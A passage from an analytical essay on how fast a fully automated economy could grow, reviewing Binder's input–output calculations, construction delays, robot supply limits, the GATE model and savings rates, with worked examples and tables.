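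A humanoid fit for factory work that cost $100,000 today would cost about $22,000 after a hundredfold increase in total production if its cost halved with every three doublings, and about $43,000 if its cost fell at Unitree's rate. At ARK Invest's rate it would cost $1,000, which is probably less than its motors and batteries alone. Binder's $30,000 is therefore a reasonable guess for a mass-produced robot, if the durable version uses much the same parts as a car. If the industry has built about 100,000 robots so far, a hundredfold increase means ten million, which would take a single production line ten years at Tesla's target of a million a year.

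## Growth rates computed from input–output tables

A robot's price says little about the factories, mines and power plants needed to make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio for American manufacturing at least includes the factories, whose capital takes about two years to produce its own value. (Their research note for Forethought gives the underlying figures, $2.6 trillion of output and $5.4 trillion of capital, in billions. This is evidently a slip, since American companies own about $27 trillion of plant and equipment.)

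An industry that reinvested everything would double sooner than that, because the capital it added in the first year would also produce output. Its doubling time would be 1.4 years if no capital wore out, or 1.7 years if 8% wore out annually. Davidson and Hadshar's own estimate of a year or less also allows for labor, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods and would still cost something if robots did it. They expect the gains from round-the-clock operation to outweigh this cost, and think that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four.

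The ratio is still a crude guide, because manufacturers make machine tools but also goods, such as breakfast cereal, that can't be used to build factories. Input–output tables can correct for this, and they also include the power plants and roads that the ratio leaves out.

### Von Neumann's method with two industries

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder notes that the projection came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy with fixed production methods can expand.

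A two-industry economy is enough to show the method. In this example, robots do all the work and cost nothing, and machines wear out at 10% a year.

| To produce one unit a year of | Machines in place | Energy used each year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1 | 0.3 |
| Energy | 2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the economy produces one unit of machines a year. Energy output, E, has to supply the machine makers and the energy industry itself, so E = 0.3 + 0.1·E, which gives E = 1/3. The two industries together need 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 5/3 units of machines in place. If the economy grows at a rate g, it has to add g times this stock each year and replace another tenth of it. Machine output must cover both:

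1 = (g + 0.1) × 5/3

The maximum growth rate, g*, is therefore 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in about 17 months.

With 100 machines, this economy would use 60 to make machines and 40 to produce energy. It would make 60 new machines a year and use 10 of them as replacements, so the stock would grow by 50. Any other split would add fewer. If 50 machines produced energy, some energy would go to waste and the stock would grow by only 40. If only 30 produced energy, energy would run short, the equivalent of 25 machines would stand idle and the stock would grow by 35.

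A machine factory considered alone, with free energy, could grow at a rate of 0.9 a year and double in nine months. Estimates based on a single factory overstate growth because they leave out suppliers, and the error increases with each supplier omitted.

The same calculation works for hundreds of industries. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. On the fastest path all industries grow at the same rate, and

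x = M·x + R·x + g·B·x

For each dollar of an industry's output, M lists the materials and services the industry uses up, B lists the capital goods it needs in place, and R lists the replacements it needs each year. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result in matrix algebra, only one growth rate satisfies this equation with every industry producing a positive amount. No other mix of industries can sustain faster growth.

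### Binder's calculation from the 2017 tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Davidson and Hadshar credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their manufacturing ratio, so the two estimates are not independent. Binder used the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed ones, and kept 398 industries. From other official statistics, he took the amount of equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. He then added highways, water systems and public power companies, which raised the capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He set household consumption and foreign trade to zero.

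If labor were free and plants ran as they did in 2017, g* would be 0.61 a year. This is a continuous rate, so output would grow by 84% each year and double every 1.1 years.

That is about twice the maximum of 28.3% in the earlier AK example, mainly because Binder counts less capital. The example used a capital–output ratio of 3, which is typical when the capital stock includes houses. An economy that produces about $20 trillion a year with $34 trillion of productive capital has a ratio of 1.7. By the AK formula, it could grow by 59% a year, before subtracting wear, if it reinvested everything. With the same capital, the detailed tables and the simplest model give similar results.

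Binder next replaced free labor with robots and computers, at roughly the prices in the previous section. He added two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centers. Every industry buys robots in proportion to its physical work and rents computing in proportion to all its work. The robot industry buys the same mix of parts as makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and its plants resemble car factories. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents of robots and 5 cents of data centers. These costs only lower g* from 0.61 to 0.56.

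Running plants for more hours matters more. Binder considered one case in which every plant runs around the clock except for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, and another in which no plant ever stops. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| | Plants used as in 2017 | Wartime hours | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
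| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the capital needed for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays before new capital is ready | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

With wartime hours and all the changes, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. The calculation assumes that machines wear out at the same annual rate no matter how many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to use, g* in the top row would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at wartime hours and 9 points lower with no stops.

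If the economy grew this fast, construction would rise from 5% of American output today to 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%. Robots and data centers together would account for about 2%.

### Higher robot, mining and energy costs

If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, g* would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 at 2017 hours and from 0.79 to 0.46 at wartime hours. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but by his own figures it cuts the growth rate by about two fifths. The economy would still double in about two years or less. The result therefore requires robots to cost no more than a few hundred thousand dollars, though they need not be as cheap as $30,000. At the top of Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain, computing alone would cost a hundred times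 as much as Binder assumes, and growth would slow far more.

Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits. Halving the metal content of an ore means digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same metal. Binder estimates that if the economy were five times its present size, copper mines would need twice as much capital per ton. At ten times, the ore would be getting close to 0.1% copper. Below about that level, the remaining copper is inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring and motors, though it makes them somewhat larger, and neither aluminum nor iron is scarce. Binder puts the total effect of poorer metal ores at about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

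Fuel is a much larger problem. If oil, gas and all other mining needed five times as much capital, g* at wartime hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, mostly because of oil and gas. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. An economy growing at a rate of 0.59 would quadruple in less than two and a half years.

Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also modeled an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at costs projected for 2030. Before accounting for construction delays, g* is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, which is too little to last through a night. The rate of 0.59 accounts only for a doubling of the capital needed for mining and fuel, so it is probably too high for an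 economy that gives up fossil fuels without better technology.

### Construction delays

Capital produces nothing while it is under construction, and this delay reduces growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster. If everything in the two-industry example took half a year to become productive, g* would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. A delay of one year would lower it to 0.33.

In Binder's model, a two-year delay for buildings alone lowers g* from 0.79 to 0.49. His main case assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders don't commit all the materials at the start, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay corresponds to a one-year project. This assumption is demanding, because many factories take longer. It is not far-fetched, though, as Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

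### Other rich countries

To check whether American data are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data seem faulty. Among the other 16, g* ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54. The figure for the United States is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables.

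This makes it unlikely that the result comes from an oddity in American statistics. It is a weaker test of the method, because these countries produce things in similar ways and the same simplifications apply to all of them. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he would expect its g* to be somewhat higher because its industries use more labor and less capital.

### Production methods for an economy with cheap labor

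The calculation so far replaces every worker with a machine and changes nothing else. Factories still have offices, driver's cabs and personnel departments, and still use expensive equipment designed to save on wages. In a second calculation, Binder lets producers switch to existing methods that suit cheap labor. He also gives each industry its own construction delay, set to the shortest that builders have achieved. The starting point is then 0.68 a year at wartime hours.

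The change he trusts most, removing everything that exists only because people work there, raises g* to 0.88. Offices account for the biggest saving, followed by management and administrative services.

Three other changes are less certain:

- **Better management.** The best plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce roughly 50% more than average from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of the gap between good plants and bad ones.
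- **Shorter-lived equipment.** Very fast growth favors cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder's limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get are estimates by the AI model Claude, with no measurements behind them.
- **More labor and less machinery.** Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so producers would use more labor and less specialized equipment. In the model, half the industries cut their other capital by more than half. This extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a drop of more than 90%.

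With all four changes, g* reaches 1.28, or 1.41 with the most optimistic figures for equipment.

Binder gets some evidence on the last point from history, since American industry used more labor and less machinery in the past. He compared tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and found 97 products that he could match across at least some of these years. A computer program then chose the year with the best method for each product. Each method includes all of its inputs, so an aluminum smelter that uses the 1972 method must also use the 1972 amounts of construction and legal services.

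| Production methods | g* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No offices or other costs of employing people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also older methods, only for goods such as steel and electricity that can be compared in tons or kilowatt-hours | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| No offices, better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labor | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
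| No offices, better management, shorter-lived equipment and older methods for all 97 products | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year. The lower end has much better support than the upper end, which requires several rough estimates to all be right. The range also leaves out the rising cost of mining and fuel. If switching to electricity slowed this economy by the same proportion as the first one, the range would be roughly 0.6 to 1.2.

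Improvements also raise growth by a smaller percentage as growth speeds up, because construction delays then reduce it more. Suppose capital takes half a year to become productive and doesn't wear out. If it then produces output equal to its own value each year, g* is 0.70. Doubling its productivity raises g* to 1.13, and doubling it again raises g* to 1.71.

### Why the maximum growth rate has fallen since 1947

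In Binder's figures, the free-labor g* of the American economy has fallen by more than half since 1947, although the country has become far richer, because companies have mostly used new technology to save labor. A modern steel mill might need five workers where an older one needed fifty, but it uses much more machinery per ton of steel. This saves money when workers are expensive. If labor is free, saving it is worth nothing, and the extra machinery only makes the mill slower to copy.

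In the two-industry example, suppose a new process needs half as many workers to make machines but 1.5 units of machines in place instead of 1. A company that has to pay wages might well adopt it, but g* would fall from 0.50 to 0.36.

The comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because in 1947 companies still could not get equipment fast enough after the war and used what they had very intensively. In 1948 American manufacturers had a third less fixed capital per dollar of output than in 1929. Low capital per dollar of output raises g*, whether it comes from the production method or from a temporary shortage of machines. To model plants running wartime hours, Binder also increases output by the same factors for every year, based on how much spare capacity factories had in 2017. Factories in 1947 had less spare capacity, so this makes the older methods look better than they were, though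 it is hard to tell by how much.

### Fixed recipes and hidden industries

Input–output tables record what the average company in an industry bought at that year's prices. Binder's calculation applies these averages to an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share. The machinery industry of 2017 made lawn mowers and air conditioners as well as machine tools, and a machine tool may need more capital or scarcer parts than the industry's average product. Leontief's success with steel is reassuring, but it involved a much smaller change over five years.

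On the other hand, producers can change their methods when prices change, which a fixed recipe does not allow. Binder's second calculation suggests that this could raise g* considerably. Estimates based on fixed recipes are therefore probably too low on balance, unless some product is hard to make faster and has no good substitute.

Production of advanced computer chips may be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, as some readers argued. Chip factories are among the most expensive in the world and depend on highly specialized equipment. Binder's data on capital cover only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its broad industry. In his model, a chip plant therefore needs the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general.

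Replying under the name djbinder, he distinguished between how fast today's economy could grow and how fast an economy with the best mix of industries could grow. He argued that in the second case, chips are a small part of the capital stock, and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a broad industry category.

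His argument is fairly strong for steady growth. Chips make up about half the capital in data centers, and data centers are only 0.5% of output. Making all robots and computing ten times as expensive leaves g* at 0.46. If chips needed ten times as much capital as he assumes, the direct effect on data centers would be smaller than that. Chips also go into other machines, so the total effect would be somewhat larger. The argument is much weaker for the first few years, when the chip industry would still be small and have to expand many times over.

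Broad categories can make growth look too slow as well as too fast. American g* is lower in the coarse tables than in the detailed ones because averaging hides the industries that can expand with little capital. The coarse estimate would be too high if the economy could not do without an industry that needs a lot of capital.

### If some work still needs people

All these rates depend on machines doing every job in the industries that produce capital goods and their supplies. This is a weaker assumption than full automation of the economy, because machines need not replace doctors or babysitters, but it is still a strong one. Jones and Tonetti argue that a few tasks that machines cannot do would hold back everything else.

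Binder replies that people who lose other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If people had to do only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to master the last tasks by then. At a growth rate of 0.59, twentyfold growth takes about five years. But he also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If only a quarter of the workforce could, production could grow only fivefold, which takes less than three years. So Binder is right that a few such tasks need not prevent rapid growth at first, but they could end it within a few years if they proved hard to automate.

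### Physical output and GDP

Binder's growth rates measure how fast the economy's physical output grows, and he does not convert them into gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods and services at market prices. The tables are in dollars, but this does not distort the result much. If the price of steel doubled while every factory used the same amount of it, the entries in the tables would change but g* would stay the same.

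Even if physical output doubled every year, GDP could grow much more slowly. Suppose factory products account for 20% of spending and grow by 60% a year, while services that people provide account for the rest and grow by 2%. Total output then grows by about 14%, less than half the 30% that counts as explosive. If goods became so cheap that their share fell to 10%, growth would drop to 8%. An economy that put most of its output into new factories would grow much faster, because factory products and construction would make up most of its spending.

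Binder considers physical output the better measure, because military power and material living standards depend on how much an economy can build. That is reasonable for those purposes, but his rates are therefore not directly comparable with GDP forecasts, including those he criticizes as too low.

### A possible rate is not a forecast

The maximum growth rate is what an economy could achieve if machines did all the work, owners reinvested everything and governments allowed it. Vasco Grilo makes this point in a note on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

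Binder argues separately that it would happen once AI could do the work. He expects slow adoption to delay it by a few years at most, because generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also expects regulation to fail in the long run, because any state or country that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer than those that did not.

There is much less evidence for these arguments than for the growth rates. People can start using a chatbot on a computer they already own, while an automated steel industry needs new plants, permits and power lines. Competition between countries does make a lasting worldwide ban difficult, but a country that permits automation would still need ores, energy and the equipment to make the first robots before it could get ahead. A few suppliers control some of that equipment.

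## Simulations of the path from today's economy to an automated one

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries. For the United States, that mix includes far more machinery and construction than it has today. The country now produces mostly consumer goods and services, and restaurants and hospitals can't make machine tools. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, the economy would first have to expand the few industries that make capital goods.

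The two-industry economy from the last section shows how long that can take. Its maximum growth rate is 50% a year, which requires 60 of every 100 machines to make other machines. Suppose it starts with only 20 making machines and 80 producing energy, most of it for households. It then makes 20 machines a year and needs 10 of them as replacements, so its stock grows by 10% a year, a fifth of the maximum. Even if households gave up all their energy, growth would not speed up at first, because the economy would still make only 20 machines a year.

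If households use the same amount of energy as before and every spare machine goes where it is needed, the stock of machines after t years is 80 + 20·e^(0.5t). In effect, 80 machines keep supplying households while the other 20 multiply at the maximum rate.

| | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-making | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| All machines | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Energy | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
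| Everything, with the right mix from the start | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

Energy doubles last because the economy already produces a lot of it compared with what the machine makers need.

### A formula for the first doubling

Binder begins the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with an even simpler model. Investors build an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows at g*. The existing economy also sends it a fraction f of its yearly output, Y:

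dK/dt = g*·K + f·Y

If the existing economy stays the same size and the automated sector starts from nothing, the solution is

K(t) = (f·Y/g*)·(e^(g*·t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. With a capital–output ratio of v, that takes capital worth v·Y. Putting this in for K and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g*) · ln(1 + g*·v/f)

The table uses a ratio of 3.

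| Share of output invested in the automated sector (f) | g* = 0.3 | g* = 0.6 | g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

Binder considers 13% a rough upper limit for f, because that is the share of American output that now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. For a g* of about 0.6, he rounds the time to the first doubling to five years at 13% and twelve years at 0.1%, so investing 130 times less makes it take less than three times as long. A sector that starts with a tenth of the money lags only by the time it takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.8 years at this rate. The growth rate matters more, since halving it doubles the time needed for any given amount of growth.

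A capital-to-output ratio of 3 is too high for the automated sector, because capital that produces a third of its own value each year cannot grow by 60% a year. With the ratio of 1.7 that Binder's own data imply for productive capital, the two times fall to 3.6 and 11.5 years.

But the formula also assumes that a dollar taken from the existing economy buys whatever the automated sector needs. An economy with few machine-tool makers can't supply many machine tools at any price, so the formula may still be too optimistic about the first few years.

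### Binder's simulation with 71 industries

To include this problem, Binder simulated the transition industry by industry, using American tables with 71 industries because the more detailed tables made the calculation too slow. The simulation holds household consumption and net exports at today's levels and puts all additional output into new capital.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its capacity allows. The planner can build new capital only from the output left after supplying every industry, replacing worn-out equipment and serving households. The planner aims to end with the largest possible economy whose mix of industries is the one that grows fastest.

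The choice of goal makes little difference over a long enough period. A result called the turnpike theorem implies that even a planner who wanted only shoes would first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip takes the highway even if it is not on the direct route.

In the simulation, machinery and primary metals double within months, because today's output is tiny compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which Binder uses to measure energy production, are the slowest of the key industries because they are already large, which leaves less slack to redirect, and because new power plants need a lot of capital. Since every industry needs energy, he treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size.

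| Without construction delays | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after | Reaches eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, today's plant use | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, today's plant use | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with plants running around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, and by the third the economy is close to its maximum growth rate. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling by more than the higher growth rate alone would explain, because it also immediately raises the output of existing plants while new ones are still scarce.

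With round-the-clock operation, a construction delay of half a year before new capital becomes productive lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a delay of one year lengthens it to 5.6. Each month of delay adds about three months because one round of construction has to supply the equipment for the next. Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which would make the first doubling take about four years.

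That assumes very fast construction. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when cost is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. A two-year project corresponds to a delay of about one year, in which case the first doubling takes more than five years.

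The planner could also dismantle some of the country's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. Binder finds that this saves a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials. Most existing capital produces things that people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use in a factory. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars makes almost no difference, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

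### Whether enough robots could be built

With round-the-clock operation, Binder's simulated economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Denain and Rivière reached that estimate by looking for the part that would run out first. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and today's entire world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times what the industry built in 2025. Reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold under heavy demand.

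Factories are a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if most makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

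Binder's path is near the top of what these figures allow. If production grew at a steady rate from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million robots a year over three years, factories would have built about 5 to 8 million robots by the end of the third year. To reach a total of 20 million by the end of the fourth year, they would have to build another 12 to 15 million in that year. This is possible if production keeps growing at the same rate, but Denain and Rivière expect most of the first year to go into building factories, which would leave fewer robots at the end of the third.

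On the other hand, their estimate assumes that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. It also covers only humanoids, though a simple robotic arm could do many of the jobs in Binder's economy.

The start could be slower than either calculation implies. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes Elon Musk telling analysts in July 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robot has "no existing supply chain" because everything on it is new. The delay from building a supply chain would matter most in the first year or two. After that, energy and raw materials limit Binder's economy much more than robots do.

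### GATE

Binder's simulation begins on the day machines can do every job. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes, covers the years before that, when AI can do some jobs but not others. It has three parts:

- **Computing.** Spending on chips, data centers and research increases the supply of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
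- **Automation.** Training larger AI systems increases the share of tasks that AI can do. The remaining computing power runs digital workers, and the hardest tasks need about a billion times as much of it as the easiest.
- **Production.** Digital workers, people and capital produce output, some of which pays for more computing.

In the model, a planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research to make people as well off as possible over time. People value consumption next year about 5% less than consumption now. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that still need people limit how much the automated ones can raise output. Technology outside AI is assumed not to improve.

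In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI can do 50–70%. They had expected the tasks still left to humans to slow growth much more.

These rates depend on automation continuing. GATE's production function implies that if unlimited AI workers could do 30% of tasks but never learned any others, output would rise by about 80% with the same capital, and about 2.5-fold once capital had caught up. An economy growing 20% a year would reach that limit in five years.

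Potlogea and Ho also tested whether obstacles would slow growth in the model. They made research ten times less rewarding for the investors who fund it, had investors assume a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and prevented people who lost their jobs from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The result is therefore fairly robust to the obstacles they considered, which do not include the need for robots. In its announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that software can replace people in every task in GATE, although many tasks would need additional equipment.

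The model also makes it cheap to build capital quickly. Adding I to a capital stock of K in a year costs I + I²/(2K), so adding 30% to the stock costs only 15% more than the new capital is worth. (The paper gives an example in which about 70% of very rapid investment is wasted, but its own formula gives a loss of about 27%.) Costs rise much more steeply for computing hardware, because chip factories take about two years to build. GATE treats all other capital as one kind that any output can become, so it leaves out the shortage of machinery and energy that delays Binder's economy.

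The model's least believable result is that, with the default settings, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. That is nearly a quarter of world output and more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion a year the model starts from. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing far too little, since AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Errors in the model seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Making investors uncertain and research less rewarding lowers AI spending only from 24% to 15% of output, and the default run shows the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

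Epoch AI recommends the GATE model for studying general patterns and does not present the results as its own forecasts. It also warns that some settings produce numerical errors.

### Gradual automation, hesitant owners and permits

Neither simulation follows a realistic path from beginning to end. Binder includes robots, steel and power plants but starts with full automation. GATE automates tasks gradually but leaves out most of the physical economy. The starting point matters a great deal, since automation at its historical pace barely raises output by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's model.

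Binder expects gradual automation to lengthen his timeline in some ways and shorten it in others. Investors may be slow to redirect their money, and the first automated builders will still be learning. But by the time machines can do every job, the economy may already have shifted towards robots and capital goods, which would shorten the first doubling.

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar are much more optimistic about this intermediate stage, arguing that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. Binder's results make this hard to believe, because even with robots doing all the work around the clock and no construction delays, energy output takes almost five years to grow eightfold. A tenfold increase in less time would require AI managers to get far more out of the same energy and equipment.

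Both simulations also rely on a planner who coordinates every industry. A real steel company would have to decide whether to build a mill before knowing whether machine makers would expand and buy the steel. Prices would provide some of this coordination. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. This would give owners of idle factories a reason to reopen them and might draw more people into factory work for a time. But it would also make physical goods more expensive at first, so a market might not protect living standards as his planner does.

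Permits could cause a longer delay. Binder's estimate of six months to build a large factory runs from groundbreaking to operation, so it excludes the time needed to get approval. In the United States, approval for a major power line or mine can take more than four years, the time in which his simulated economy doubles its energy output. A government might waive these rules if it feared falling behind a rival, as governments have done in wartime, or add new ones under pressure from displaced workers.

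## How much output would be reinvested

An economy reaches its maximum growth rate only if its owners reinvest everything left after replacing worn-out capital, which nobody does today. The United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital, as Binder points out.

Some economies have saved much more. China has invested more than 40% of its output in most years since the mid-2000s, peaking at about 47% around 2011. American households consumed more than 70% of the country's output in 1939 but only about half in 1943 and 1944. Their consumption hardly fell in absolute terms because output grew so quickly. However, most of the output they did not consume went into weapons and soldiers' pay rather than new factories.

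The difference between these rates greatly affects growth. In Binder's main case, g* is 0.59. If capital wears out by 8% a year, the AK formula implies that an economy saving 20% of its output would grow by about 5% a year, and one saving 40% would grow by about 19%. If the owners of an automated economy saved as little as Americans do now, growth would be faster than today but far from explosive.

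Today's savings rates may be a poor guide, though. If a shortage of workers no longer held down the return on investment, people might save more.

### A rule for choosing between consumption and growth

Economists usually model how much owners reinvest by finding the point where an owner would gain nothing by moving a dollar of consumption from this year to a later one. In an AK economy, an invested dollar earns a return of g* after depreciation, because capital grows at that rate when owners reinvest everything.

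People have two reasons to consume now rather than wait. They are impatient, so they value well-being less the later it comes, and ρ is the yearly rate at which that value falls. They also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by θ%. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much at θ = 1 and an eighth as much at θ = 3.

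If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar therefore falls by θ·g a year. The owner has no reason to save more or less once the return exactly covers both costs:

g* = ρ + θ·g, so g = (g* − ρ)/θ

With g* = 0.59, ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, growth is 0.49/1.5, or about 0.33 a year, and the economy doubles in 2.1 years. Since full reinvestment would give 0.59, people reinvest about 55% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. If 8% of capital wears out each year, the savings rate including replacements is about 61%.

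| θ | Growth rate | Doubling time | Share reinvested after replacements | Same share if ρ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 83% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 55% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 42% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 4.2 years | 28% | 33% |

θ makes more difference than ρ, because the return on capital is so high that ordinary impatience hardly counts against it. With ρ at 0.1, output grows by more than 30% from one year to the next only if θ is below about 1.9. A higher g* would relax this condition. At the lower end of Binder's range for production methods suited to cheap labor, where g* is 1, growth would be 0.30 even with θ = 3.

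### Estimates of θ

Binder puts θ between about 1 and 2, which may be too low. He cites *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), but that review measures how much people dislike risk, not how willing they are to postpone consumption. It finds a value of about 1 for risk aversion in economics research. For postponing consumption, it cites an earlier estimate that corresponds to a θ of about 3.

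That estimate comes from research on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/θ, which measures how many percentage points faster people's consumption grows when the return on saving rises by one point. *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2013) collects 2,735 estimates from 169 studies. They average 0.5, which would make θ 2. But researchers tend not to publish negative or statistically insignificant estimates, which pushes the average up. After correcting for this bias, Havranek gets roughly zero from data on whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 from data on households that own assets. The second range, which he considers the best guide, implies a θ of 2.5 to 3.3. He also concludes that the evidence does not support elasticities above 0.8, which correspond to a θ below 1.25.

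Surveys of economists give lower values. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 experts how governments should weigh future benefits against present ones. The most common answer for θ was 1, and the average was 1.35. For ρ, the most common answer was zero and the average was 1.1% a year, according to a passage quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). These answers are largely ethical judgments about public policy, so they are weak evidence of how much the owners of robot factories would save.

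Experiments suggest that people are much less patient than this. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, find an average discount rate of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. If that were ρ, growth at θ = 1.5 would be only 0.17. But many people save at ordinary returns of a few percent, which they would not do if they discounted the future that heavily. The experimental rates probably also reflect participants' shortage of cash or their doubts about whether the experimenter will pay.

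Evidence on actual behavior therefore favors a θ of 2 to 3 over Binder's 1 to 2, which would put growth at about 0.16 to 0.25 in the example. But θ could be lower for the people who matter most here, for two reasons. First, *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havránek, Horváth and colleagues, 2014) reports that studies of rich households and asset holders find systematically higher elasticities. Second, the estimates come from small changes in modest returns, and a household that ignores a rise from 3% to 4% might still respond to a return of 59%.

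### Fixed savings rates in Binder's simulation

Binder doubts that any model of saving is reliable in an economy changing so quickly, so *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* tries a range of fixed savings rates. The table shows how long energy production takes to grow, assuming plants run around the clock.

| Savings rate | Doubles, no construction delay | Quadruples, no construction delay | Doubles, half-year delay | Quadruples, half-year delay |
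|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 3.8–3.9 years | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
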